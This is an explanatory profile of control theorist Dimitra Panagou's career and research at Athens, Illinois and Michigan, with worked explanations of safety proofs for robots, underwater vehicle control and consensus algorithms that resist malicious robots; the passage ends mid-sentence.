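# Dimitra Panagou: Career and Research in Safe Multi-Robot Control

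## Who is Dimitra Panagou, and how did her career develop?

Dimitra Panagou is a control theorist and roboticist at the University of Michigan, where she is a professor of robotics and directs the Distributed Autonomous Systems and Control (DASC) Laboratory. Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer a physical system by measuring what it is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and correcting the difference. Panagou studies how to control drones, spacecraft, marine vessels and ground vehicles, alone and in teams, and how to prove before they set out that they will stay safe. Her university page describes her program as addressing "real-world, safety- and time-critical problems via provably correct solutions".

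### What it means to prove a robot safe

In a recorded explanation for University of Michigan Robotics' *Robust robot teams*, Panagou gives the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying among buildings and other quadrotors. It cannot measure the wind directly and has to estimate it in flight. It also has imperfect information about its surroundings, and it must choose between a path that runs past the obstacles and one that goes around them.

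An engineer starts on this problem by writing down the drone's state, which is its position, heading, speed and tilt at one moment. The control input is what the onboard computer can command, here the thrust of the rotors. Limits on the input, such as the motors' maximum thrust, are called input constraints. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety rules, such as staying at least two metres from the nearest building. A controller is a rule for choosing the input from the state, and it is safe if a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If x(t) is the state at time t and S is the safe set, this means that x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for every later t.

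A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof of that implication. A cart rolling towards a wall provides a simple example. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the cart's speed and a the strongest deceleration its brakes can deliver. Requiring only that d not fall below zero is too weak, because the cart can meet that rule even when a crash is unavoidable. A cart 10 metres from the wall, moving at 8 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever the controller does.

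The designer therefore adds a second rule, that the cart must always have room to stop:

h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Under full braking, the distance d and the stopping distance v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. If a controller leaves the cart unrestricted while h is positive and brakes fully the moment h reaches zero, then h can never become negative from any starting state in the safe set, which completes the proof.

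This argument covers every starting state, whereas a test drive covers only one. But it holds for the real cart only as far as the equations describe the cart accurately. If the brakes are wet and deliver 1.5 metres per second squared where the designer assumed 2, the guarantee no longer holds. The designer can restore it by assuming the weakest brakes the cart is likely to have, but the cart will then start to slow down earlier than it usually needs to. Wind and an imperfect map require the same tradeoff for the quadrotor, whose state has many more variables.

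If a second cart with its own controller takes the place of the wall, the two carts form a small multi-agent system, meaning a group of robots or vehicles that each make their own decisions and affect one another. The safe set now has to cover the distance between every pair of robots. Ten robots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Yet each robot controls only its own input, and it knows about the others only what it can sense or what they transmit. A broken or hacked robot can transmit false information. Flying makes all of this harder because, according to *Robust robot teams*, airborne robots have much less time to react and have to allow for battery life, landing zones and the weather.

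### From Athens to Michigan

Panagou received her Diploma in 2006 and her PhD in 2012, both in mechanical engineering, from the National Technical University of Athens. These dates come from her biography in *Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Safety via Trust Adaptation* (2023), Georgia Tech's notice for a seminar she gave there. During her doctorate, she was twice a visiting research scholar in the United States, in the University of Delaware's mechanical engineering department in spring 2009 and at the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, in fall 2010.

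From 2012 to 2014 she was a postdoctoral research associate at the Coordinated Science Laboratory of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. She returned to the GRASP Lab for a month in June 2013.

She joined Michigan's Department of Aerospace Engineering as an assistant professor in September 2014. She then received early-career awards from NASA in 2016, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in 2017 and the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2020, according to *Dimitra Panagou*, a profile from the university's Automotive Research Center.

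Her promotion to associate professor also came in 2020, when the university's Board of Regents approved it in May. University of Michigan Robotics' *Congratulations to promoted Robotics faculty of 2020* (2020) listed her as core faculty, although her post was in Aerospace and Michigan did not yet have a robotics department. She moved to the robotics department when Michigan created it, in July 2022, and kept a courtesy (secondary) appointment in Aerospace. The biography at Georgia Tech gives the date of that move as the start of her associate professorship in Robotics, but she had already held the rank for about two years.

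On May 21, 2026, the regents approved her latest promotion, to "professor of robotics, with tenure, and professor of aerospace engineering, without tenure" (The University Record, *Regents approve faculty promotions*). The newspaper marks anyone receiving tenure in the round with an asterisk, and her name has none, so she already held tenure. The year comes from University of Michigan Biomedical Engineering's *Congratulations to BME Faculty on Promotions* (2026), which covers the same round. That department's professors were to take up their new ranks in late summer and early fall, and hers presumably took effect around then.

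Panagou has tenure in Robotics, her academic home, and a secondary appointment without tenure in Aerospace. This arrangement is common for professors with appointments in two departments.

Anyone who looks her up will find other versions, because university staff have not brought every page into line:

- The Automotive Research Center has her as a full professor of robotics since 2026 but still as an associate professor of aerospace engineering.
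- MIDAS's *Dimitra Panagou*, from the university's data science institute, gives the full rank in both fields, as the regents did.
- MICDE's *Dimitra Panagou*, from the institute for computational engineering, also gives the full rank in both, yet under affiliations it has Aerospace Engineering alone.
- Her own page still has her as an associate professor in both departments.
- The heading of the Georgia Tech notice made her an assistant professor in March 2023, almost three years after she had stopped being one, and the biography underneath contradicts it.

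The regents confer the rank, so their list is the one to follow.

Panagou's career moved from mechanical engineering to aerospace to robotics. The fields are more closely related than they look, because control theory does not belong to any single university department. The mathematics that keeps a cart from hitting a wall also applies to a boat or a satellite once the engineer has written down the right equations of motion.

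### The DASC Lab

Panagou's group, the DASC Lab, works in room 3010 of the Ford Robotics Building in Ann Arbor. The university had nearly finished the building when it announced her 2020 promotion. The lab says it studies planning, learning and control for autonomous robots, with an emphasis on safety, resilience and provable guarantees. Resilience here means that a robot team can still finish its task when some members fail or send false information.

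Panagou's DASC Lab, now the Distributed Autonomous Systems and Control Lab, was previously the Distributed Aerospace Systems and Control Lab, the name used in the undated *Robust robot teams*. The new name suits the lab's move from the aerospace department to the robotics department, though Panagou may not have made the two changes at the same time. It also suits the work better, since the vehicles include cars and boats.

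The DASC Lab has pages on its former students, including William Bentz, Kunal Garg and James Usevitch. All three earned doctorates in aerospace engineering.

Bentz started in 2015, the year after Panagou arrived, so the group dates back to at least then. Bentz's thesis, finished in 2020, was about flying robots that work alongside people and move their sensors to cover a whole area. Bentz is now an attitude (pointing direction) control systems engineer for spacecraft at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

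Garg was there from 2016 to 2021 and wrote about fixed-time stability, which means that a system reaches its goal within a time limit that does not depend on where it starts. He then held a postdoctoral position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Arizona State University's *Kunal Garg*, and is now an assistant professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Arizona State.

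Usevitch, a student during the same years, studied how the members of a network can reach agreement when some of them are hostile, and is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Brigham Young University. Garg and Usevitch have continued to publish with Panagou, and both are among her co-authors on a 2024 survey of control barrier functions, the general form of the quantity h in the cart example.

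Two of the three former students are professors and the other is at NASA, which shows that the training carries over to spacecraft engineering as well as to academic work on control. However, three people are a small sample, and a laboratory has good reason to highlight its successes.

Much of the lab's money comes from the military and from companies that make or run vehicles. According to the Automotive Research Center, Panagou has been the sole leader of grants from the research offices of the US Army, Air Force and Navy, and from Ford, Toyota Motor North America and Amazon. Two of the defence projects ran through the centre, from 2016 to 2018 and from 2018 to 2021.

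The group works with physical robots as well as proofs. A photograph in Newman's *Dimitra Panagou earns Research Excellence Award* shows its members with a team of networked four-wheeled robots at M-Air, the university's netted outdoor test site. The lab's news for January to July 2025 lists eight accepted conference papers, six at robotics meetings and two at the Conference on Decision and Control, the main annual meeting of control theorists.

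### Standing in the field

In 2023 Michigan's College of Engineering gave Panagou its George J. Huebner, Jr. Research Excellence Award, which is for sustained excellence in research. University of Michigan Robotics' *Dimitra Panagou* gives the year and also lists a team award from the same college under 2020. Newman, writing for the robotics department, highlighted her progress in limiting the damage when someone hacks a swarm of autonomous vehicles, and in accounting for how much battery each vehicle in a network has left while the network still completes its task. The prize is internal to the college where Panagou is a professor, and Newman's article is a university announcement, warm in tone as such announcements usually are.

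She has also represented Michigan in the Center for Autonomous Air Mobility and Sensing (CAAMS), a research centre for drones and other self-flying aircraft. The NSF supports the centre under a program that pairs universities with industry. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The future of autonomous airborne drones* announced it as a five-year partnership based in the university's aerospace department. Newman dates its founding to 2022, so the first term should end in about 2027.

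University of Michigan Robotics' *U-M partners with autonomous air mobility center* introduced Panagou, then an associate professor, as the university's site director for CAAMS, the only autonomous air mobility centre that the NSF funds. The other members were Colorado Boulder, Brigham Young, Virginia Tech, Texas A&M and Penn State. The centre's main research areas include machine learning for aviation and assured autonomy, meaning autonomy that comes with evidence of its safety. A site director spends time with companies and government agencies as well as other academics, which matters for Panagou's research because her guarantees depend on her assumptions about real aircraft.

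Two invitations from outside Michigan are better evidence of what her peers think. On December 17, 2024, she gave a plenary lecture, a talk to the whole meeting, at the Conference on Decision and Control, where the audience was largely people who prove theorems about control systems. The IEEE Control Systems Society lists the lecture as *Towards Safe and Resilient Autonomy using Synergistic Control, Estimation and Learning* (2024). Safety and resilience are also the two properties her lab puts first. On May 22, 2025, the DASC Lab reported that she had given a keynote at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), one of the largest robotics conferences, to an audience made up largely of people who build robots.

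## What did she work on in Athens and Illinois?

Panagou wrote her doctoral thesis, *Viability Control for Nonholonomic Systems*, in Kostas Kyriakopoulos's laboratory at the National Technical University of Athens. The Control Systems Lab dates it to March 2012 and lists its application as compensating for disturbances to underwater robots. She had worked on such robots for about six years by then. The earliest conference paper on her publication list, from 2006, is about locating an underwater vehicle relative to a target with a laser-based vision system, and one from 2009 addresses the effect of currents.

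### A vehicle that cannot push itself sideways

She and Kyriakopoulos studied a vehicle with two thrusters at the back. Running them together drives it forwards or backwards, and running them unequally turns it, but nothing on board can push it sideways. The vehicle is underactuated because it has only two controls for three kinds of movement in the horizontal plane.

A car has a similar problem. Its wheels do not let it slide sideways, yet a driver can still get it into the space alongside by going back and forth. Engineers call this kind of limit, on a vehicle's velocity but not on where it can eventually go, a nonholonomic constraint. The underwater vehicle is more awkward than the car, because it does slide sideways and the controller has no direct command over the slide. If u is its forward speed, v its sideways speed and ω its rate of turn, then

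m₂₂ dv/dt = −m₁₁uω − drag

where m₁₁ and m₂₂ are its effective masses in the two directions, including the water that it has to push aside. Neither thruster appears in the equation. The vehicle drifts outwards when it turns at speed, and the controller has to wait for drag to slow the drift.

Now suppose that the vehicle has to hold a position in front of a target on an underwater wall, and that it works out its own position from a camera image of that target. If it loses sight of the target, it also loses track of where it is. Put the target at the origin with the wall along x = 0, and let ψ be the vehicle's heading, α half the camera's angle of view and y_T half the target's width. The two edges of the view meet the wall at y − x tan(ψ − α) and y − x tan(ψ + α), so the whole target is visible when

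y − x tan(ψ − α) ≤ −y_T and y − x tan(ψ + α) ≥ y_T

If a vehicle with a 60-degree camera is one metre straight in front of a target 40 centimetres wide, it can turn only about 19 degrees before part of the target leaves the picture. But the vehicle has no sideways thrust, so it must turn to correct a sideways error. A current makes this conflict worse, because the vehicle can stay still in a steady current only by pointing along it, and the target may lie in another direction.

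### Steering with a dipole field

Reaching the goal is difficult even without the camera. Roger Brockett, a control theorist, had shown that no continuous rule depending only on the current state can make a nonholonomic vehicle settle at one chosen position and heading. The rule must either change with time or be discontinuous. *Control of nonholonomic systems using reference vector fields* (2011), by Panagou, Tanner and Kyriakopoulos, uses discontinuous rules. Herbert Tanner, of the University of Delaware, had earned his doctorate in the same Athens laboratory in 2001. The three had published a first version of the idea in *Dipole-like fields for stabilization of systems with Pfaffian constraints* (2010).

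A vector field assigns an arrow to every point of the plane. The idea is to draw the arrows so that any path along them ends at the goal with the right heading, and then to make the vehicle line up with the arrows. The three took their pattern from the electric field of a dipole, a pair of opposite charges very close together:

F(r) = λ(p·r)r − p(r·r)

Here r is the vehicle's position relative to the goal, p points in the direction the vehicle should face on arrival, and λ is at least 2. With p = (1, 0) and λ = 2, the formula becomes F = (x² − y², 2xy).

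At (−1, 0), directly behind the goal, the arrow is (1, 0) and the vehicle can drive straight in. At (0, 1), directly to one side, the arrow is (−1, 0), which points backwards. A vehicle that follows the arrows from there drives a half circle of radius ½ through (−½, ½), where the arrow points straight down, and reaches the goal facing along p. At (1, 0), in front of the goal, the arrow is (1, 0) and leads away from the goal, so the vehicle has to reverse while facing along the arrow.

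For a unicycle (the standard model of a wheeled robot that can drive and turn but not slide), the controller has two parts. It turns the robot so that the error s between its heading θ and the arrow's direction shrinks at a rate proportional to s. It sets the speed in proportion to the distance from the goal, forwards if the goal is ahead and backwards if it is behind. To prove that this works, Panagou and her co-authors used a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that the controller makes shrink over time:

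V = ½(x² + y² + s²)

dV/dt = −k₁|x cos θ + y sin θ|√(x² + y²) − ks² ≤ 0

The constants k₁ and k are positive, so V never grows. It can stop shrinking for an instant when the robot is directly beside the goal, as at (0, 1), because there the robot moves at right angles to the direction of the goal. The robot is still moving, so it passes that point and V starts to fall again. At the goal, the field vanishes and gives no direction, so a robot that starts there with the wrong heading needs a separate rule, which is to turn on the spot.

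In *Control Design for a Class of Nonholonomic Systems Via Reference Vector Fields* (2015), Panagou, Tanner and Kyriakopoulos extended the method to the marine vehicle. They treated the sideways drift as a disturbance and showed that it stays bounded if the product uω is bounded and goes to zero as uω does. With suitable controller settings, position, heading and drift converge to zero. They simulated the vehicle in still water and left outside disturbances to later work.

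### Keeping the target in view

The field guides the vehicle to its goal but doesn't account for the camera, and a half-circle approach can easily move the target out of view. Panagou addressed this problem with viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a system can stay within given limits indefinitely. If K is the set of states that satisfy every constraint, its viability kernel contains the states in K from which some permitted control keeps every constraint satisfied indefinitely.

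For the cart in front of a wall, K contains every state with d ≥ 0, while the kernel contains only the states from which the cart can still stop in time. That kernel has a one-line formula, but most kernels don't, and computing one numerically means checking a grid of states. The underwater vehicle has six state variables, so a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion points.

Panagou and Kyriakopoulos, in *Control of underactuated systems with viability constraints* (2011), avoided that computation. They looked for a controller that keeps the vehicle inside the whole of K, and for this they only needed a condition at its edge. Write each constraint as c ≤ 0. Where c is below zero, the vehicle may move in any direction open to it. Where c equals zero, its velocity must not make c increase:

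∇c · (velocity) ≤ 0

If several constraints reach zero at once, the velocity has to satisfy this condition for each of them. The vehicle must also be able to produce that velocity. If no such velocity exists at some point on the edge, no controller can keep the vehicle in K from there.

The two then combined a pair of controllers. One follows the dipole field to the goal, and the other turns the vehicle to face the target. A weight σ blends them. It equals 1 while the target is well inside the picture, so that the vehicle simply follows the field, and falls steadily to 0 as the target approaches an edge:

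command = σ × (go to goal) + (1 − σ) × (face target)

At the edge only the second controller acts, and the designer chooses its settings so that it meets the edge condition.

While the second controller is active, the vehicle does not follow the field, so the proof that it reaches the chosen point no longer holds. Panagou and Kyriakopoulos therefore widened the goal to any position at the desired distance from the target, with the vehicle facing it. The vehicle may end up viewing the target from an angle instead of straight on, which is acceptable for many inspections but not for docking.

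In one simulated run with only the field-following controller, the vehicle lost sight of the target for part of the journey. In a run with the combined controller, the vehicle started with the target near the left edge of the picture. The controller kept the target from crossing that edge, then did the same at the right edge when the target moved towards it. The vehicle reached the enlarged goal without losing sight of the target.

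The guarantee is weaker than it first appears. The edge condition concerns velocities, but thrusters produce forces, so the actual speed and rate of turn take time to reach their commanded values. As with the cart, a rule based on position alone acts too late. Panagou and Kyriakopoulos added an inner controller that makes the error in speed and rate of turn shrink exponentially, and they relied on tuning to keep the thrust within its limits. They also assumed that the controller has access to the full state.

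The 2011 paper left currents and other disturbances for later work. *Viability control for a class of underactuated systems* (Panagou and Kyriakopoulos, 2013), the journal version in *Automatica*, used the same method and marine vehicle and added an analysis of robustness to a class of bounded disturbances. The disturbances must be bounded because a strong enough current will overpower any thruster. The evidence was again a proof supported by simulation.

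Panagou and Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, also worked on the case where the target moves. Their 2012 conference paper and 2014 journal article deal with keeping a leader robot in a follower's view among obstacles. The leader can leave the camera's angle of view or go behind a wall, and if it rounds a corner quickly enough, the follower cannot keep it in sight. A guarantee of visibility therefore has to restrict the leader too, and the journal article treats visibility as a cooperative task.

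### One function for each robot

At Illinois, Panagou worked with Dušan Stipanović and Petros Voulgaris on larger teams of robots. Each robot had to avoid collisions, stay in communication range and reach its own destination. In *Multi-objective control for multi-agent systems using Lyapunov-like barrier functions* (2013), they showed how to combine these three objectives into a single function for each robot. They developed the method further in a journal paper, *Distributed Coordination Control for Multi-Robot Networks Using Lyapunov-Like Barrier Functions* (2016).

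In the lecture slides *Multi-Agent Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Panagou (2019) begins the construction by writing each safety rule as an inequality. Two robots must stay at least d_s apart, so c = (distance between them)² − d_s² ≥ 0. Every robot must also stay in a circle of radius R₀, so c = R₀² − (distance from the centre)² ≥ 0.

The next step turns each inequality into a barrier, b = −ln c, which rises to infinity as c falls to zero. A robot that always moves downhill on b will never reach the edge, but it may not reach its destination either, because the lowest point of b can be somewhere else. Panagou and her colleagues therefore used a recentred barrier, an idea from earlier work by Adrian Wills and William Heath. It subtracts the barrier's height and slope at the destination r_d:

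q(r) = b(r) − b(r_d) − ∇b(r_d)·(r − r_d)

Now q is zero at the destination and still infinite at the edge. For a circle of radius 10 metres centred on the destination, q = −ln(1 − s²/100) at a distance of s metres from the centre, so q is 0.29 at 5 metres, 1.66 at 9 metres and infinite at 10. Squaring q makes the result nonnegative, and a smooth switch turns off the collision terms for robots that are too far away to matter.

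A robot with several neighbours has several of these squared terms, V₁, V₂ and so on. The last step merges them:

M = (V₁^δ + V₂^δ + …)^(1/δ), V = M/(1 + M)

When δ is large, M is close to the largest term, so the most urgent constraint dominates. Terms of 3 and 4 give M = 5 when δ = 2 but about 4.02 when δ = 10. The merged V is zero at the destination and approaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. It is "Lyapunov-like" because, like a Lyapunov function, it measures progress towards the goal. It is also a barrier. The robot turns to face downhill on V.

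A robot's speed needs a separate rule because its neighbours are moving too. Both robots' motions affect how fast the gap between them changes. At the minimum distance, their combined motion must not shrink the gap, which is the edge condition from the underwater work applied to a pair. Panagou's rule requires the robot whose own motion closes the gap to adjust its speed. If one robot follows another along a line at 1.5 metres per second and the one in front is moving at 1 metre per second, the follower has to slow to 1 by the time it reaches the minimum distance. The robot in front can carry on as planned. Panagou calls this "semi-cooperative" avoidance, and its advantage is that most of the team need not change course or do extra computation.

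The theorem states that every robot avoids collisions, stays inside the circle and "almost surely" converges to its destination. The qualification allows for deadlock. V can have flat points away from the destination, where the pull of the goal and the push of the constraints cancel, and Panagou acknowledges in her proof sketch that robots may get stuck there. At best, the designer can choose δ so that these points are saddles, like the top of a mountain pass, where the slightest nudge gets the robot moving again. The proof of safety does not depend on this choice, so even a stuck robot avoids collisions.

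The sensing assumptions are more demanding. In *Distributed Control of Robot Swarms* (Panagou, Stipanović and Voulgaris, 2016), a book chapter on the same approach, each follower measures the positions of the robots in its sensing area and exchanges position, heading and velocity with those close by. A leader sends each follower its destination. The slides assume that the leader's broadcasts are reliable everywhere inside the circle, and the proof treats turning as much faster than travelling. The avoidance rule uses the speed a neighbour reports. If the robot in front reported 1 metre per second while moving at 0.5, the follower would match the reported speed and hit that robot. The slides list sensing and communication errors among the challenges for multi-agent systems.

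Besides the proof, the 2013 paper reports simulations of nonholonomic vehicles in which the method was effective. Such a simulation can show that the controller is workable and what the robots' paths look like, but it cannot test the sensing assumptions if they are built into the simulation.

Panagou also looked for ways to reduce the need for collision avoidance. In *Decentralized Goal Assignment and Safe Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks* (2014), written with Matthew Turpin and Kumar, the robots can exchange destinations. Suppose one robot has to go from (0, 0) to (10, 1) and another from (0, 1) to (10, 0). Their paths cross, and together they travel about 20.1 units. If they swap destinations, their paths are parallel and the total falls to 20. Robots that can communicate choose the assignment with the shortest total distance, and they use the barrier functions only when that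 assignment could still lead to a collision.

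## What did her early-career awards support, and what did her lab produce?

Within six years of arriving at Michigan, Panagou had won early-career grants from NASA, the Air Force and the National Science Foundation. In a separate Army-funded project on robot teams with a faulty or hostile member, her group progressed from proving theorems to running a field test.

### A flying camera for someone with busy hands

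Panagou's 2016 NASA grant supported "The AstroNet: A Human-Centric Network of Free-Flying Space Co-Robots". A co-robot is a robot that works alongside people. NASA selected eight university proposals in that round and offered each up to $200,000 a year for up to three years.

William Bentz, then her doctoral student, worked on such robots. In *Expanding human visual field*, Bentz, Qian and Panagou (2022) describe a flying robot that films the tasks a person cannot see and streams the video to their augmented reality headset. They suggest spacewalks as one use.

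The system infers where the tasks are from the person's gaze, which the headset tracks. The software adds up where the person has looked and fits a set of bell-shaped peaks to the total. Each peak marks a region with one task in it. The robot then uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how useful each action is in each situation, to learn which region to film. Here, the situation is the person's last few tasks. If someone usually checks a gauge after tightening two bolts, the robot should learn to show the gauge after the second bolt. *Unsupervised Learning of Assistive Camera Views by an Aerial Co-robot* (Bentz, Dhanjal and Panagou, 2019) presented an earlier version that relied on head movements instead of gaze.

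For the 2022 paper, 24 people each attended four two-hour sessions. They built toys while watching for buttons that flashed at random times and needed a response. In some trials they worked without help, in others the robot chose the view, and in the rest it followed their commands. Bentz and colleagues measured completion time, reaction time and head-turning speed, and used questionnaires to assess usability and workload. The robot that followed commands is the more demanding comparison, because almost any extra view might be better than none. The learning is worthwhile only if it spares people the effort of giving commands and still shows them the right thing.

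This research closely matches the AstroNet proposal, but the shared subject does not establish that NASA paid for it. Bentz's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Coverage Control and Estimation in Collaborative Networks* (2020), also describes drones that cover an area and return periodically to a charging station, with more of the work going to drones that have more power left.

### Missions with deadlines

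In 2017 Panagou won a Young Investigator grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) for a project on turning mission orders into motor commands. *AFOSR Awards Grants to 58 Scientists and Engineers* reports that the 58 winners came from more than 230 proposals and shared about $20.8 million, an average of roughly $360,000 each over three years. The final report, *From High-Level Task Specifications to Geometric Control via Lyapunov Abstractions* (Panagou, 2021), has the same title as the project and gives its term as September 2017 to August 2021, a year longer than the standard grant.

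An operator might want a drone to reach one place within ten minutes, avoid another, and reach a third within twenty. A Lyapunov function can prove that the drone gets ever closer to its goal, but often not that it arrives on time. If V is the measure of distance and shrinks at a rate equal to V itself, it halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero. Panagou and her student Kunal Garg used a stricter condition, of which one version is

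dV/dt ≤ −(π/T)(V^1.5 + V^0.5)

where T is the deadline. Under this condition V reaches zero before T from any starting point. With a deadline of 10 seconds, a system that just meets the condition takes 5 seconds from V = 1, about 9.4 from V = 100 and about 9.9 from V = 10,000.

No real motor can meet that condition from every starting point. At V = 10,000, V would have to fall at more than 300,000 per second. Garg and Panagou therefore had the controller solve a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the gentlest control input that respects the motors' limits, keeps the vehicle in the safe set and meets the deadline condition. If no input does all three, the controller relaxes the deadline condition. Panagou reports a proof that the problem has a solution, and identifies cases in which the solution also meets the deadline.

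The project returned to the underactuated marine vehicles Panagou had studied in her doctorate and developed a controller designed to meet a deadline despite disturbances, errors in the estimated state and limits on the input. The evidence for this controller was a proof and a numerical study. In all, the grant produced five journal papers and 12 conference papers. It fully funded one doctoral student, who graduated in April 2021 and was presumably Garg, a co-author of 13 of the report's 17 references. It also partly funded three postdoctoral researchers.

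### The National Science Foundation grants

Panagou received a CAREER award, which the NSF gives to junior faculty. The Automotive Research Center dates it to 2020 and University of Michigan Robotics dates it to 2016. 2020 is much more likely, because the aerospace department's news list has the award between her promotion to associate professor in 2020 and a team prize for 2019–20. Someone may have confused the award with her NASA grant, which dates from 2016. The department says the CAREER award recognised "her work in autonomy", but none of the three pages gives a project title or an amount.

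Panagou also shared a $1.2 million NSF grant with Samet Oymak, Necmiye Ozay and Sze Zheng Yong, which UC Riverside (2019) announced. They planned to develop supervisors (software that oversees a controller) that use advance information to keep systems such as fleets of self-driving cars safe. CPS-VO's *Data-Driven Modeling and Preview-Based Control for Cyber-Physical System Safety* appears to describe the same project and dates it from January 2020 to December 2024. One aim was to learn how uncooperative vehicles behave, with provable bounds on the error.

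### Agreement when a robot lies

Panagou's Illinois controllers relied on robots sharing their true positions and speeds. Her Army-funded project, *Adversarially Robust Coordination for Autonomous Multi-Vehicle Systems*, which ran from 2018 to early 2021, dropped that assumption. It aimed to let vehicles complete a mission without collisions even when an attacker feeds false data into their wireless links. The Automotive Research Center lists her as the project's leader and James Usevitch as its student, with one partner from the Army's ground vehicle centre and one from the company SoarTech.

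Much of the work concerns consensus, in which every robot settles on the same number, such as a heading or a coordinate of a meeting point. Usually, each robot repeatedly replaces its number with an average of its own and those it receives from other robots. A single robot that sends false numbers can badly distort the result. If a robot holding 5 receives 4, 5, 6 and a false 100, it averages all five numbers and moves to 24.

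Heath LeBlanc, Shreyas Sundaram and colleagues had already published a remedy, the Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR) algorithm. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of misbehaving robots to allow for. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues describe the rule in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022). Each robot sorts the values it hears, then discards the F highest of those above its own value and the F lowest of those below, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It averages the rest with its own value. With F = 1, the robot in the example drops 100 and 4 and moves to (5 + 5 + 6)/3, or about 5.33.

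The robot discards an honest 4 along with the false 100, and it does not find out who lied. A subtler liar could send 5.9. The robot would then discard the honest 6 and accept the 5.9, and by repeating that value the liar could pull the whole team towards it. But the liar could not pull any robot outside the range of the honest values. With at most F liars, any lie above that range is among the F highest values a robot receives, so the robot discards it. It discards lies below the range in the same way.

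This depends on the designer choosing F correctly. If two robots send 100 and the designer allowed for only one, the robot holding 5 keeps one of the false values and changes its own value to 29.

### How many connections the team needs

The filter keeps the robots' values in range but does not by itself make them agree. For example, ten robots might be split into two groups of five, with each robot receiving values from everyone in its own group and one robot in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each robot receives a single differing value and discards it as extreme. The two groups never agree, even though every robot reports its true value.

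LeBlanc and colleagues measured this kind of connectedness with r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot that hears at least r robots outside its group. The two camps are only 1-robust. In her lecture slides, *Theory and Algorithms for Safe and Resilient Multi-Agents Systems*, Panagou states that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for consensus if no robot has more than F misbehaving neighbours.

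For F = 1 the network must be 3-robust, so at least one robot in one of the camps receives values from three robots outside its camp. One of the three may send a false value, but the other two send the other camp's true value. The filter removes at most one of those two, so at least one true outside value enters the average and moves the robot's value towards the other camp's.

A team's size limits how robust its network can be. If seven robots are split into groups of three and four, no robot can hear from more than four robots outside its own group. Seven robots can therefore be at most 4-robust, which meets this condition for one misbehaving robot but not for two. Meeting it for two would require 5-robustness and at least nine robots.

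### Following leaders without trusting them

If the followers hold values near 5 and a leader sends 20 to raise them to that value, the filter can't distinguish the instruction from an attack. A follower that receives 20 from only one robot discards it.

In *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018), Usevitch and Panagou used several leaders that send the same value, and the followers need not trust any of them. The network must have strong (2F + 1)-robustness, which means every group of followers contains at least one robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. Some follower then receives the value from at least F + 1 honest leaders, which is more than the filter can discard.

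With F = 1, a follower holding 5 might receive 5 from another follower, 20 from each of two honest leaders and 100 from a dishonest one. It discards the 100, moves to (5 + 5 + 20 + 20)/4 = 12.5 and continues towards 20. As it nears 20, it passes the honest leaders' value on to followers with fewer direct links to the leaders.

Robots in a moving formation need a whole trajectory, and averaging conveys even a single number only gradually. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus with Time-Varying Leaders in Discrete-Time Systems* (2019), by Usevitch and Panagou, presents a method based on copying instead. In the formation system that Panagou describes, the leaders encode the path of the formation's centre as a few parameters and transmit them. A follower accepts a message only if at least F + 1 neighbours send identical copies, and then forwards it. At most F of its neighbours send false messages,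 so at least one of the copies is true. If every follower has 2F + 1 neighbours nearer the leaders in the chain, at least F + 1 of them send the true message, which is enough for the follower to accept it. Each follower then reconstructs the path and adds its own place in the formation.

Usevitch, Garg and Panagou also combined resilience with the deadline work in a 2018 paper on getting a formation into place in finite time with limited inputs. The Air Force report and the Army project both list the paper. The slides include an example with 80 robots, each with up to five misbehaving neighbours.

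### Seven robots in the field

Panagou assumes that a network of robots is vulnerable and looks for ways to connect the robots so that they can filter out bad information before it causes a collision or takes them off their route. "We do not focus on how the adversary will penetrate the system," she said in the Automotive Research Center's *Building Resilience and Safety in Autonomous, Networked Teams* (2020).

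Her group simulated several kinds of attack on a team of ground vehicles, then compared the simulations with field experiments. Seven robots had to move in formation while one misbehaved. The rest kept formation, Panagou said, "even though they didn't know who the bad agents were". The centre says the followers accepted correct instructions despite the malicious robot, which fits the copying method better than the averaging one.

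A single misbehaving robot is the easiest case, and a team that survives one kind of attack may fail against another, so the proofs are the main evidence that the algorithm can withstand attacks. The field test adds evidence that it can work on real vehicles.

Filtering protects the robots' information, but a hostile robot can send truthful messages and still drive into its neighbour. Panagou listed a defence against this as ongoing work. Each normal robot assumes that the hostile ones will act as harmfully as they can, and chooses its own input to stay safe even then. She and Usevitch published papers on the problem in 2021 and 2022.

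### Measuring robustness and checking the proof

To rely on these guarantees, a designer has to know how robust the network is. Checking the definition directly means going through every pair of non-overlapping groups of robots, which is 966 pairs for seven robots and about 1.7 billion for twenty. Measuring robustness is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

Usevitch and Panagou turned it into a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let b₁ and b₂ be lists of zeros and ones that mark the members of the two groups. Let L be the network's Laplacian matrix, which has each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever one robot hears another. For a robot in the first group, the corresponding entry of Lb₁ is the number of outsiders it hears. The program then looks for the pair of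 groups with the weakest outside connections:

minimise t, subject to every entry of Lb₁ and Lb₂ being at most t

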